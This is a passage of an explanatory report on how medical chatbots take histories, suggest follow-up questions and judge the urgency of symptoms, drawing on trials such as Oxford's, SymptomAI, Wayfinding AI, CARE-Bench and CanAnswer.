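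More recent simulations are designed to copy these habits. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, simulated lay users reveal minimal, partial or full details in their first message, with probabilities drawn from 10,965 real conversations. The simulated patients in *PersonaChatBench* (2026) differ in trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information, while the medical facts of each case stay the same. These changes address what users leave out, but not how they choose among the suggestions in a reply, the step where the Oxford participants lost more accuracy.

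### How far the results apply

The participants were acting, so they felt no pain or fear, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told the *New York Times* that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. Real patients could do better or worse than the participants did. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without having to remember a written description, and may care enough to read the whole reply. But the participants had just read a clear account of their symptoms, which real patients have to put into words themselves. They also had no reason to be embarrassed about mentioning blood in the toilet, as a real patient might be.

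The scenarios were also easier than many real cases. The doctors chose common conditions and rewrote each case until the best level of care was clear to a trained professional. The office worker's bleeding is harder to judge. Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare conditions or less typical symptoms.

The comparison with the control group depends on what other sources of advice people have. The NHS runs a free, well-known website with advice on symptoms, and many people in the control group used it. That site is harder to beat than a random page of search results or no information at all. Search engines have also changed since the trial, when their AI-written summaries were in limited use. The trial had no group that spoke to a nurse or doctor, so it can't show how far chatbot users fell short of people with professional advice.

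In the University of Oxford's press statement *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the GP Rebecca Payne said that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". The haemorrhage conversation supports her warning, but the averages support only the weaker claim that these chatbots were no safer a guide to urgency than the sources people already used.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

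All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that current models answer health questions much better and are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The company did not say how often the old model asked one, so the new rate could still be low. In May 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 gave the dizzy user a page of advice before asking its questions.

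Giving the models more medical knowledge would not by itself have helped the Oxford participants much in naming conditions, because the models already named them 94.9% of the time when they had the facts. The models had more room to improve in recommending the right level of care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, which tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes without human users, reports a best score of 78% and no overall improvement in newer models. The models released in 2026 may well do better.

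It is still unknown whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot. A non-exhaustive search in early December 2026 found no published trial that repeats the Oxford design with newer models. In their review, Wang and colleagues found only ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, and these mostly recorded what people thought of chatbots or said they would do.

Two large Google studies resemble the Oxford trial but measure other things. In the SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues had people describe their own symptoms to a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among those who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the system included it in its top five suggestions 77.7% of the time. Chatbots in the Oxford trial mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but the cases and scoring differ too much for a strict comparison. The SymptomAI result also doesn't show which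 of the five suggestions users believed. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 American adults. People who used its specially designed chatbots were more likely to feel ready for a doctor's appointment than those who used an ordinary one. The researchers asked about preparedness, confidence and satisfaction, and had clinicians rate the conversations, but did not test whether participants had judged their symptoms correctly.

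A completed Chinese trial could answer the question more directly. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes an experiment with 6,360 adults, which ran from April to July 2025, according to another copy of the registration. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, guessed the cause and chose a level of care. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers can see whether using the chatbot improved a person's first answer or led them to abandon a correct one, which the Oxford design could not show.

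The search found no published results from this trial either. The researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes, but search engine users only if they finished in under three. If people who rush tend to do worse, that rule would remove more of them from the chatbot group, so any published results would make the chatbot look better than it was.

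## Chatbots that question the user before answering

The Oxford participants often left out details that a doctor would have asked about, and Andrew Bean suggested that chatbots ask for them. Researchers call this *context-seeking*, whether the chatbot asks before or while answering. It can recover facts that users leave out, but it cannot prevent the larger loss, which came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

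### How a doctor takes a history

When a patient says "I've been feeling bloated", a doctor usually asks questions before offering an explanation. The doctor asks when the bloating started, how often it comes, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse, then asks about other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and diseases in the family. Doctors call this taking a history, and much of diagnosis depends on it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. Some of that agreement was due to the letters, which gave the doctors information before the patients had said anything.

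Taking a good history also involves correcting the user's question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how experts talk with lay people. Experts "zoom in" on missing details, "zoom out" to find the person's wider aim, and "reframe" a question that rests on a doubtful assumption. The office worker who asks whether diet could be causing the bloating needs that question reframed, because the bleeding matters more.

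### Fixed, flexible and free questioning

A developer can make a language model take a medical history by placing instructions before the user's first message. Breda and colleagues wrote five sets of instructions for SymptomAI, Google's experimental symptom interviewer, and used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with each set.

| Strategy | What the instructions require | When possible diagnoses appear |
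|---|---|---|
| User-led chat | Respond as usual, but only to health questions | Whenever the chatbot offers them |
| Fixed questions | Work through a set list of standard medical questions | At the end |
| Flexible questions | Cover the same ground in any wording and skip what doesn't apply | At the end |
| Free questioning with a running answer | Choose whatever questions best narrow the possibilities | After every message |
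| Free questioning with a final answer | Choose whatever questions best narrow the possibilities | At the end |

The four interviewing versions could ask no more than two questions at a time, and most had to finish within six turns.

The choice of questions could matter a lot to the office worker. The fixed list covers where the symptoms are, when they began, how severe and frequent they are, what helps or worsens them, existing conditions, risk factors such as family history, and the effect on daily life. It would probably reveal the relative's cancer. But it has no question about age or other symptoms, so a worker who mentioned only bloating could answer every question truthfully without mentioning blood. The flexible version does ask about accompanying symptoms, giving fevers and chills as examples. A chatbot that chooses its questions freely might ask about bleeding in its first reply,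 or it might never ask.

### Whether interviewing improved accuracy

Google ran the study in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 American users enrolled, and 13,917 of them finished at least one conversation with their randomly assigned version. At the end of the chat, the researchers asked participants what a health professional had diagnosed. If a participant had not yet seen one, they asked again two weeks later. Only 1,228 people gave a usable answer. Three family doctors reviewed 517 of those cases, so the comparison between strategies is based on a few hundred people.

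Two of the doctors read each conversation with SymptomAI's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor received both lists and SymptomAI's own, without knowing who had written which, and marked a list as accurate if the participant's reported diagnosis appeared anywhere among its five. SymptomAI's lists were accurate more often than the doctors', but the doctors had only the chat to work from and could not ask questions of their own.

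All four interviewing strategies were more accurate than the user-led chat, by more than chance would easily explain. The two strategies based on standard medical questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases, and the two that let the chatbot choose its questions were accurate in 72.1%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of a few percentage points for the medical questions.

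Breda and colleagues report that interviewing gave "an average of 27.57% higher accuracy" than user-led chat, but they don't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The interviewing strategies were accurate about 75% of the time overall, so user-led chat was accurate about 47% of the time if the gain is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative. The published significance tests fit percentage points much better, because a gap of only 16 points, with 517 people split across five groups, would have been too small to produce the results reported for all four strategies.

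Missing facts may not explain the whole gap. The interviewing versions were instructed to list five diagnoses, while some user-led chats ended without a list. The researchers favoured complete conversations when selecting cases for review, which should have reduced this problem, but the missing lists may still have counted against the user-led chat.

When the researchers gave the finished conversations to newer and larger Gemini models, the lists of diagnoses improved only slightly, which suggests that a better model would not have closed the gap by itself. The researchers could not test whether the newer models would have asked better questions.

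The study provides less evidence about red-flag symptoms. Only five of the 1,228 people reported a cancer, and two weeks is probably too short for many cancer investigations. For the 87 people with digestive conditions, SymptomAI's accuracy was 60.9%, well below the 72.6% average for all 1,228. (The paper's text gives 77.7% as the overall figure, but its tables list that number for a separate survey panel.) The accuracy figures also covered only people who had seen a professional and reported the result, so they could not include errors where SymptomAI wrongly reassured someone who then stayed at home.

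### Getting users to notice the questions

A chatbot's questions are useful only if people answer them. In one SymptomAI conversation, a user typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with four questions, the user answered "Headache", and the chatbot asked five more about the headache. When the user then wrote that the fatigue had lasted about a year, the chatbot gave a general list of causes and advised seeing a professional. The user later reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, and the reviewing doctors judged that the conversation contained too little information to support that diagnosis.

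Sayres and colleagues designed another Google prototype, Wayfinding AI, to make such questions easier to notice and answer. They ran four studies with 163 people, who all asked about their own health. The first three studies consisted of hour-long interviews with 33 people in total, and the team used the findings from each study to change the design.

In the first study, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering, and all ten answered its questions. In the second, the prototype gave longer answers, with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". People still said they liked the longer answers.

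The researchers' solution was a two-column screen, with the conversation and the chatbot's questions on the left and the best answer so far on the right. Of the 12 people in the third study, six preferred two columns, and four preferred a single column because it was simpler to follow. In the final version, the chatbot asks up to three questions per turn, updates its answer each time and explains what the user's latest details have changed, according to *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025).

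In the fourth study, 130 American adults used both Wayfinding AI and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes each. In the conversations that participants chose to share, Wayfinding AI's first reply included a specific clarifying question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the unmodified Gemini. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were also longer with Wayfinding AI, averaging 4.96 turns compared with 3.29.

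When participants compared the two chatbots directly, they rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant in its questions, better tailored to them and better at understanding their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which chatbot they would choose next time. The extra effort may have cancelled out part of the benefit.

These results are all ratings; Sayres and colleagues did not check whether either chatbot's answers were correct, and they told participants not to treat the answers as advice or act on them. People may well feel better understood by a chatbot that asks about their situation, even if it suggests the wrong thing. The study also changed the questions and the screen layout together, so their effects can't be separated. Later designs have also taken a different approach, suggesting questions for users to ask the chatbot.

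### Chatbots that advise too soon

SymptomAI and Wayfinding AI are research prototypes that Google instructed or trained to ask questions. CARE-Bench tests whether ordinary models identify on their own when they need more information. Hua and colleagues adapted its 500 cases from existing medical conversations and patient questions, and split many of them into two or three stages. At each stage, the model sees only what the patient has disclosed so far, and its reply should ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient to urgent care.

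The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages, and at 74 of those the right action was to ask for more information. The models did so 19.0% of the time when given only the patient's words, and 33.5% of the time when also given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With or without the instruction, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before they had the facts to choose one. A patient who accepts that advice may close the chat before mentioning the detail that would have shown the case was urgent.

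GPT-5.5, which was also one of the 11 models tested, sorted each reply into one of four categories by the main action it communicated, so these percentages don't measure how many replies contained a question. The reply to the dizzy user, for instance, asked questions, but only after giving self-care advice and emergency warnings. Sorting such mixed replies takes judgment. When two people checked a sample, one agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% of replies and the other on 85%.

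The test may also have disadvantaged wordy models, because it cut replies off at about 225 words and could remove questions at the end. The short instruction did not mention asking questions, so prompting could achieve a better result than 33.5%.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua and colleagues tried a more explicit instruction. They argue that most evaluations start too late, with a case already put into clear words. Real patients may begin with a vague or misleading complaint, and part of the work is turning it into something a clinician can use. They call the difference between the initial complaint and the usable version the *preformulation gap*. A model can score well on clearly written cases without having to clarify a complaint itself.

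To demonstrate the gap, the researchers wrote four cases that open with messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient in that case has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each answered all four cases. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers told the models to ask first about the facts most likely to change how urgent the case was, none of the 12 first replies gave such advice.

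Asking questions before answering did not always bring out the decisive fact. In a separate set of runs, a simulated patient revealed medical details only when the model asked for them. The diabetes came up in one of the three vomiting conversations without the instruction. In the three with it, the diabetes did not come up until the patient volunteered the skipped insulin. But all six conversations about a sore calf brought out the long car journey that made a blood clot more likely. The models seem to have been better at choosing questions for a sore leg than for an upset stomach.

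Four cases with one run per condition can only illustrate the problem. The models also became suitably cautious once they learned the dangerous facts. The criticism applies more to tests that use exam questions or complete vignettes than to SymptomAI, whose users described their own symptoms in their own words.

### The burden of long interviews

Asking more questions can bring out more facts, but it also gives people more chances to give up. In the SymptomAI study, about 26,000 people enrolled without finishing a conversation. Many of them may never have started one, so it is unclear how many quit because of the questions. But if longer interviews did lose more people, the accuracy figures would make those interviews look better than they were, because the figures could include only people who finished.

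The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025), in which a voice chatbot held much longer interviews, questioning 30 adults with suspected dementia about some thirty topics. Eleven of the interviews ended early. Two patients stopped because of the time, each after more than an hour, and staff ended two more interviews because the patients had to leave for appointments. The chatbot ended the other seven after mistaking something the patient or a companion said for a request to stop.

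The chatbot's long interview covered more of the important symptoms than the specialists' interviews did. The chatbot failed to raise a typical symptom from a list of 21 important ones in 13% of interviews, compared with 30% for the specialists. Breithaupt and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven, because the chatbot tried to cover everything while the specialists asked about what they judged relevant. One participant wanted the chatbot to split up questions that covered two or three things at once.

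Shorter questionnaires seem easier to tolerate. In *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection* (Welch, 2023), 260 people aged 60 and over answered a chatbot questionnaire with 21, 30 or 66 questions. Those with 66 questions rated it less useful than those with 21, but the groups did not differ on ease of use, mental effort or willingness to recommend it. People may accept a slower method if they like it. In *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms* (Welch, 2022), 69.9% of 206 people preferred a chatbot to an online form although the chatbot took longer. Neither study involved people in pain or worried about a new symptom, who may have less patience.

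### Asking questions in an emergency

A long interview can be dangerous if the user needs an ambulance. SymptomAI's interviewing instructions put the notice about urgent medical attention after the final list of diagnoses, and none of them told the chatbot to stop the interview if a danger sign appeared. The version with a running answer was supposed to give recommended next steps after each reply. With the other versions, a user with crushing chest pain could have had to answer several rounds of questions before seeing the notice, unless the model deviated from its instructions.

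The CARE-Bench results suggest that needless questions are also a problem. When a patient already needed a non-urgent appointment, the models' most common mistake was to ask for more information. The paper is inconsistent about urgent cases. One table lists asking for more information as the most common error when models had no added instruction, but the text describes it as less common than recommending a non-urgent appointment.

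Asking about danger signs first should reduce the delay. For the dizzy user, questions about weakness, speech and chest pain would come before any about food. The instruction that Hua and colleagues tested in their four cases takes the same approach, and several of the first replies it produced still named the signs that call for emergency care. The instruction mattered less when the complaint sounded alarming. Even without it, all three models answered "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. They were most likely to skip the questions when the patient had suggested a harmless explanation, such as food poisoning or a pulled muscle.

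In one *Lancet* study of such interviews, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment while doctors watched in real time, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The doctors never had to stop a conversation under the study's safety rules, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and its patients already had appointments, so it provides little evidence about people alone at home deciding whether to call for help. Google is preparing a larger, nationwide randomised study with the virtual care company Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

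## Suggested questions for the user to ask

A chatbot can ask users for facts they leave out, but many users don't know what to ask the chatbot. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) watched 15 people think aloud as they used a plain chatbot, built to resemble ChatGPT, to look into written health scenarios. Eight said the empty text box left them unsure how to begin. One wondered, "should I start with some of my symptoms or give my entire medical history?" Frequent AI users had this trouble too.

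A *suggested follow-up question* is a question the user can click to ask next. After an answer about bloating, for example, a button might read "How long can bloating last before I should see a doctor?" Some interfaces also have a menu of topics or input suggestions, which complete a question as the user types it. Goal-setting aids prompt users at the start to say what they want from the conversation.

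Suggested questions could matter for safety because people who ask what a symptom means don't always ask what to do about it. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions in large collections of chatbot conversations, separates requests to explain symptoms from questions about how serious a problem is or when to get medical attention. The office worker who asks whether diet could be causing the bloating is asking only for an explanation. A button with a well-chosen question could prompt the worker to ask about seeing a doctor. It couldn't replace the chatbot's own questions, though, because clicking it wouldn't tell the chatbot the worker's age or whether there has been any bleeding.

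### What people said they wanted

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe CanAnswer, a Chinese-language chatbot that answers questions about colorectal cancer, in *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition*. Before building it, they surveyed 56 people who had looked up health information in online communities. All but one were students, and their average age was 22. Most respondents complained of too much information or had trouble telling what to believe. They found doctors' articles hard to understand, and patients' posts easier to read but sometimes misleading or full of advertising.

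The respondents then rated how useful six possible features would be, from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (very useful).

| Feature | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested follow-up questions | 6.01 | 1.00 |
| Example questions on other topics | 5.96 | 1.01 |
| Input suggestions while typing | 5.86 | 1.18 |
| Real cases from other people | 5.75 | 1.30 |
| A scenario that the user has to explain | 4.84 | 1.53 |
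| Single-choice quiz questions | 4.64 | 1.87 |

Yuan and colleagues kept the four features that averaged more than 5.50 and dropped the other two. The top four scored so closely that their order means little. Opinions differed most about the quiz, so some respondents probably wanted it. The survey measured only what people expected to find useful, and a feature that sounds tiresome may still help them learn.

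### How CanAnswer makes its suggestions

CanAnswer uses different sources for its answers and its suggested follow-up questions. For answers, GPT-4o draws on 24 questions and answers prepared by a medical team and 2,048 more from Dingxiang Doctor, a Chinese health site whose content doctors check. The suggestions draw on 400 doctor-patient conversations from the same site, which the researchers found by searching for terms such as "colonoscopy" and "intestinal polyps".

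The software makes a suggestion in four steps:

1. It converts each question from those conversations into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar questions into 13 topics. It does this once, in advance.
2. When a user asks something, it matches the question to one of the topics. If no topic fits, it fetches no examples.
3. It fetches the ten questions within that topic that are most similar to the user's.
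4. GPT-4o receives these questions along with the user's question, CanAnswer's reply and the earlier conversation, and writes a follow-up question for the user to click.

The ten examples are meant to keep the suggestions close to what real patients ask. For input suggestions, the software searches the 2,048 questions from Dingxiang Doctor as the user types and shows the five best matches. Yuan and colleagues chose that collection because its questions are clearly worded and cover what doctors consider important. A separate menu lists 16 topics, including symptoms, family history and screening guidelines, and choosing one brings up new suggested questions.

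The researchers picked the four-step method after comparing it with three others. They generated follow-ups to the medical team's 24 questions, and three doctors with 25 to 30 years of experience rated the follow-ups from 1 to 7.

| Method | Relevance | Depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics found by BERTopic, then GPT-4o (used in CanAnswer) | 5.71 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| Topics found by k-means, then GPT-4o | 5.04 | 4.94 | 4.75 |
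| GPT-4o alone | 5.14 | 4.53 | 4.49 |
| Ready-made questions about the disease named | 2.03 | 1.99 | 3.95 |

BERTopic and k-means are two standard ways of grouping similar items. The chosen method scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than GPT-4o alone on each measure. That gain is modest given how widely the ratings varied, and the paper reports no test of whether it could be due to chance. The ready-made questions scored far lower, perhaps because they weren't based on what the user had just read.

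None of the three measures covers safety. A question about which vegetables are high in fibre could be a relevant, deep and correct follow-up to the office worker's question about diet, and still do nothing to get the bleeding examined. The matching process makes such suggestions likely, because the patient questions most similar to one about diet will usually also be about diet. GPT-4o also receives the earlier conversation, so it could return to bleeding the user had already mentioned. But the published method has no step that checks for red-flag symptoms, and Yuan and colleagues say GPT-4o's instructions encourage deeper engagement with the current topic.

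### The trial of CanAnswer

Yuan and colleagues recruited 24 people who knew little about colorectal cancer and randomly assigned half of them to CanAnswer. The other 12 had the Dingxiang Doctor website, the social network RED, a document with the medical team's 24 questions and answers, and an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot. This gave both groups access to roughly the same information.

Participants acted out a scenario that matched their age. The 19 younger people played a 25-year-old with bloating, unexplained weight loss and a test that had found blood in their stool. The other five played a 50-year-old with the office worker's symptoms and family history. The researchers suggested spending about 30 minutes learning. Afterwards, participants said aloud what they remembered, took a knowledge test and filled in questionnaires.

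| Measure | CanAnswer | Comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct points recalled | 5.17 | 3.33 | Yes |
| Knowledge test (out of 115) | 103.75 | 105.42 | No |
| Reliability of the information (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.17 | Yes |
| Usefulness of the information (1–7) | 6.25 | 5.75 | No |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 6.17 | 5.67 | No |
| Engagement (1–7) | 5.58 | 4.54 | Yes |
| Mental demand (1–7, lower is easier) | 2.50 | 4.25 | Yes |

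CanAnswer users recalled almost two more points than the comparison group but did no better on the test. The test may have been too easy to show a difference, since both groups scored above 90%. Most questions were true-or-false or single-choice, which people can answer by recognising or guessing the right option. Recalling facts without a prompt is harder, and may be closer to what someone needs to do a week later when deciding whether to call a doctor.

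The recall score counts every correct point equally, so someone who remembered five facts about diet would outscore someone who remembered only that unexplained bleeding needs a test. Both characters in the scenarios needed an examination, but the paper doesn't report how many participants thought so. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't track whether people later saw a doctor.

### Why the trial can't credit the suggested questions

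CanAnswer's users rated its follow-up questions an average of 6.33 out of 7 for usefulness, its input suggestions 6.08 and its topic menu 6.00. One user said the suggestions "help me realize what I might need to explore next." In the comparison group, six people found the ordinary chatbot hard to interact with, partly because it didn't suggest anything to ask.

These comments make it plausible that the suggestions helped, but the two groups' tools differed in many other ways. CanAnswer used checked sources for its answers, explained medical terms on request and showed posts by other patients, all in one window. The comparison group had to move between four sources that sometimes disagreed, which alone could explain why they found the task more demanding and remembered less of what they read. Yuan and colleagues note that they didn't isolate the effect of any feature. They could have isolated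 the effect of the suggestions by giving some participants a version of CanAnswer without them.

Another problem is that the researchers compared the groups on 17 measures (recall, the test and 15 ratings). Even if CanAnswer had no effect, 17 independent comparisons would have a 58% chance of producing at least one significant result. Eight of the 17 were significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but several overlap because the engagement score is the average of six other ratings. None of the eight would remain significant under the simplest correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 17.

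With only 12 people in each group, random assignment could also leave the groups quite different. Six CanAnswer users were studying AI or computing, compared with two people in the comparison group, and may have been more at ease with a new chatbot. But the comparison group included the trial's only medical student, and its members rated themselves slightly more familiar with bowel symptoms, which could have hidden a gain in knowledge among CanAnswer users. The trial didn't test what participants knew beforehand.

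The paper's usability scores for CanAnswer are also inconsistent. It reports an average of 84.03, but it states that five users gave scores of at least 80 and the other seven at least 90, which would make the average at least 85.8.

Finally, people who open a chatbot about colorectal cancer are already thinking about that disease, but the office worker is thinking about diet. He or she would probably ask a general chatbot, whose suggested questions would have to cover every possible cause of bloating.

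### Whether more trust is an improvement

CanAnswer's users rated its information as more reliable, although they scored no higher on the test. Their greater trust could be reasonable, because the comparison group's sources included RED, where anyone can post, and people should trust unchecked posts less than answers drawn from doctors' material. If CanAnswer's answers were more accurate, its users were right to trust them more.

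The trial didn't measure how accurate the answers were, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Neat, consistent answers can seem reliable because nothing on the screen contradicts them. Four people in the comparison group said they valued being able to compare sources, which is harder to do inside a single chatbot. More trust would help the office worker if CanAnswer recommended a stool test, but would do harm if it wrongly attributed the bloating and bleeding to diet. Researchers could test whether trust depends on accuracy by putting a few wrong answers into the chatbot and seeing whether users still believed them.

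Google's trial of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment found a similar gap between confidence and quality. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* analyses 866 conversations with 802 adults. The specially designed chatbots asked for background, explained what to expect at the visit and built a list of questions for the doctor, giving priority to the goals each user had chosen at the start. In surveys after 460 of the conversations, 81.4% of people who used these chatbots felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1% of those who used an ordinary chatbot.

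Doctors who didn't know which chatbot they were reviewing rated the lists of questions as about equally complete (89.0% for the special chatbots and 88.5% for the ordinary one). The special chatbots' lists fit the patient better, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. But the doctors' ratings of a conversation didn't correlate significantly with the user's own, so feeling well prepared wasn't a reliable sign that the chatbot had prepared the user well.

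This comparison was cleaner than CanAnswer's because all the chatbots used the same model and interface and differed only in their instructions. It still can't isolate the effect of setting goals, since users of the ordinary chatbot seem to have chosen goals too. About 42% of the conversations ended before covering everything the user had selected, and the doctors reviewed only completed ones. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported having seen a clinician, and about 70% of them in each group had raised the topics they had prepared. Everyone in the study had wanted help preparing for a visit, so it provides little evidence about people still deciding whether to make an appointment.

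### Older evidence from search engines and cancer clinics

Search engines offered input suggestions long before chatbots did. *Effects of Language and Terminology of Query Suggestions on Medical Accuracy* reports a test of a system that suggested health searches in different languages and in both everyday and medical terms. Unlike the CanAnswer ratings, this study measured whether people ended up with correct information. Their answers contained less incorrect content when the system showed suggestions, even if they didn't click on them. They may have learned better words for their next search from the suggestions or used them to interpret the results.

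People who did click gave answers with more correct content, but this is weaker evidence because people who choose to click may also be more careful readers. The benefits of particular languages and terms depended on a person's English and health literacy, so a medical term that helps one user may not help another much.

Doctors and nurses have for decades used a paper version of suggested questions called a question prompt list, a sheet or booklet of questions that patients might want to ask at an appointment. Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists*, found 57 studies of these lists, the earliest from 1988. Much of the best evidence comes from cancer care. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer*, combined results from 14 randomised trials with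 2,678 patients in total.

Patients who received a list asked slightly more questions, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Leaving out any one of six trials changed the conclusion. The increase was clear when somebody also explained the list or a doctor encouraged the patient to use it, but lists given without such help had no significant effect. The Italian Medical Oncology Association's guideline, *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, describes a similar pattern for patients' recall. Two of four studies that measured it found an improvement, and in both the doctor had endorsed the list.

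Han and colleagues found no significant effect on patients' satisfaction or the length of appointments. Anxiety rose very slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, though this result also depended on which trials they included.

A row of suggested questions in a chatbot is like a list given without explanation, because users see no reason to choose one question over another. The cancer trials therefore suggest that the buttons alone may achieve little. But the effect could be larger, because clicking is much easier than asking a busy doctor a question, and the chatbot answers at once. The people in the trials already had a cancer diagnosis and were seeing a specialist, so lists that helped them discuss treatment may not help someone decide whether bleeding needs a test.

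### How suggestions can lead users off course

Suggestions can also lead people away from their original question. Eight of the 15 people in the study by Ramesh and colleagues relied on the chatbot's prompts to keep the conversation going, and some ended up on topics they hadn't planned to discuss. One had meant to ask more about treatment, but "it asked me about my lifestyle, and I just followed that instead." Another had to type a reminder that treatment was the priority.

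Ramesh and colleagues warn that such drift could keep people from asking whether their symptoms need medical attention. They didn't measure how often this happened, and their example is of a person drifting from treatment to lifestyle. That detour might be harmless or even useful. But someone with rectal bleeding could spend the whole conversation on a few suggested questions about fibre and exercise, and come away thinking their habits were the problem.

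Chatbots now try to direct conversations more often. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations on all subjects, donated by 300 people. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions in about 11% of conversations. The share later rose to almost 50%.

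This figure covers questions and suggestions in the text of ChatGPT's replies, not clickable buttons. It also counts users who answered a request for more information, so part of the rise could come from questions that help a chatbot give better advice. GPT-4o did the sorting, and its labels for this task matched human reviewers' labels 75% of the time. All 300 people were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and may have been more willing than most to go along with the chatbot.

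Users followed ChatGPT's suggestions less often when they treated it as an adviser, as they often did for health, than when they treated it as a companion (25.3% of conversations compared with 42.3%). In 55.6% of the advice conversations, ChatGPT made at least one suggestion and the user followed none. This makes it less likely that suggestions routinely steer health conversations, but it also means that users would often not follow a good suggestion, such as one about when to see a doctor.

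Removing suggested questions would not keep every user on the question that matters most, because users also change the subject on their own. Sayres and colleagues found that people using the unmodified Gemini were more likely to do this than those using Wayfinding AI. One person went from asking about a vaccine to asking whether type 2 diabetes is reversible.

### Keeping the urgent question in view

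Ramesh and colleagues propose a small goal-setting aid beside the chat. Users would choose what they wanted to know from a list, and their choices would stay on the screen. The aid would keep replies to those subjects and check with the user if the conversation moved to another one. The researchers haven't built or tested it.

Such an aid could protect a user who came to ask about urgency, but it could fail one who didn't think to ask. The researchers' example goals include symptoms, treatment and nutrition, but not whether to see a doctor. If the office worker chose nutrition, holding the chatbot to that goal might make it less likely to mention bleeding. The researchers separately propose having the chatbot collect the user's symptoms first, then offer to discuss either possible causes or when to seek professional care. Every user would then see the option to ask about urgency, including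 those who came to ask about food.

Four participants found another way to deal with the blank text box. They asked the chatbot to list symptoms they might have, so that they could say yes or no to each. Such a list could be more useful than a suggested question for someone who hasn't connected two problems. The office worker might not think to mention blood when asking about bloating, but could easily tick it on a list.

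None of these studies counted how many people with a red-flag symptom failed to ask about seeing a doctor because they chose a suggested question about something else. Researchers could test this by giving people a scenario like the office worker's and comparing how many ask about urgency with the suggestions switched on and off. They could also test a version in which one button always reads "Do I need to see a doctor about this, and how soon?" That button would be easy to add, but it would make users safer only if the chatbot judged the urgency correctly.

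## How chatbots misjudge urgency

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of cases that needed only home care as more urgent. The 52% figure, which made headlines, is based on four vignettes, and a replication found that chatbots' results on those four depend heavily on the required answer format.

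### How the test worked

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only the symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as blood results, pulse and a physical examination. Three doctors chose the right level of care from four options, ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the rest were edge cases, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, for which the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

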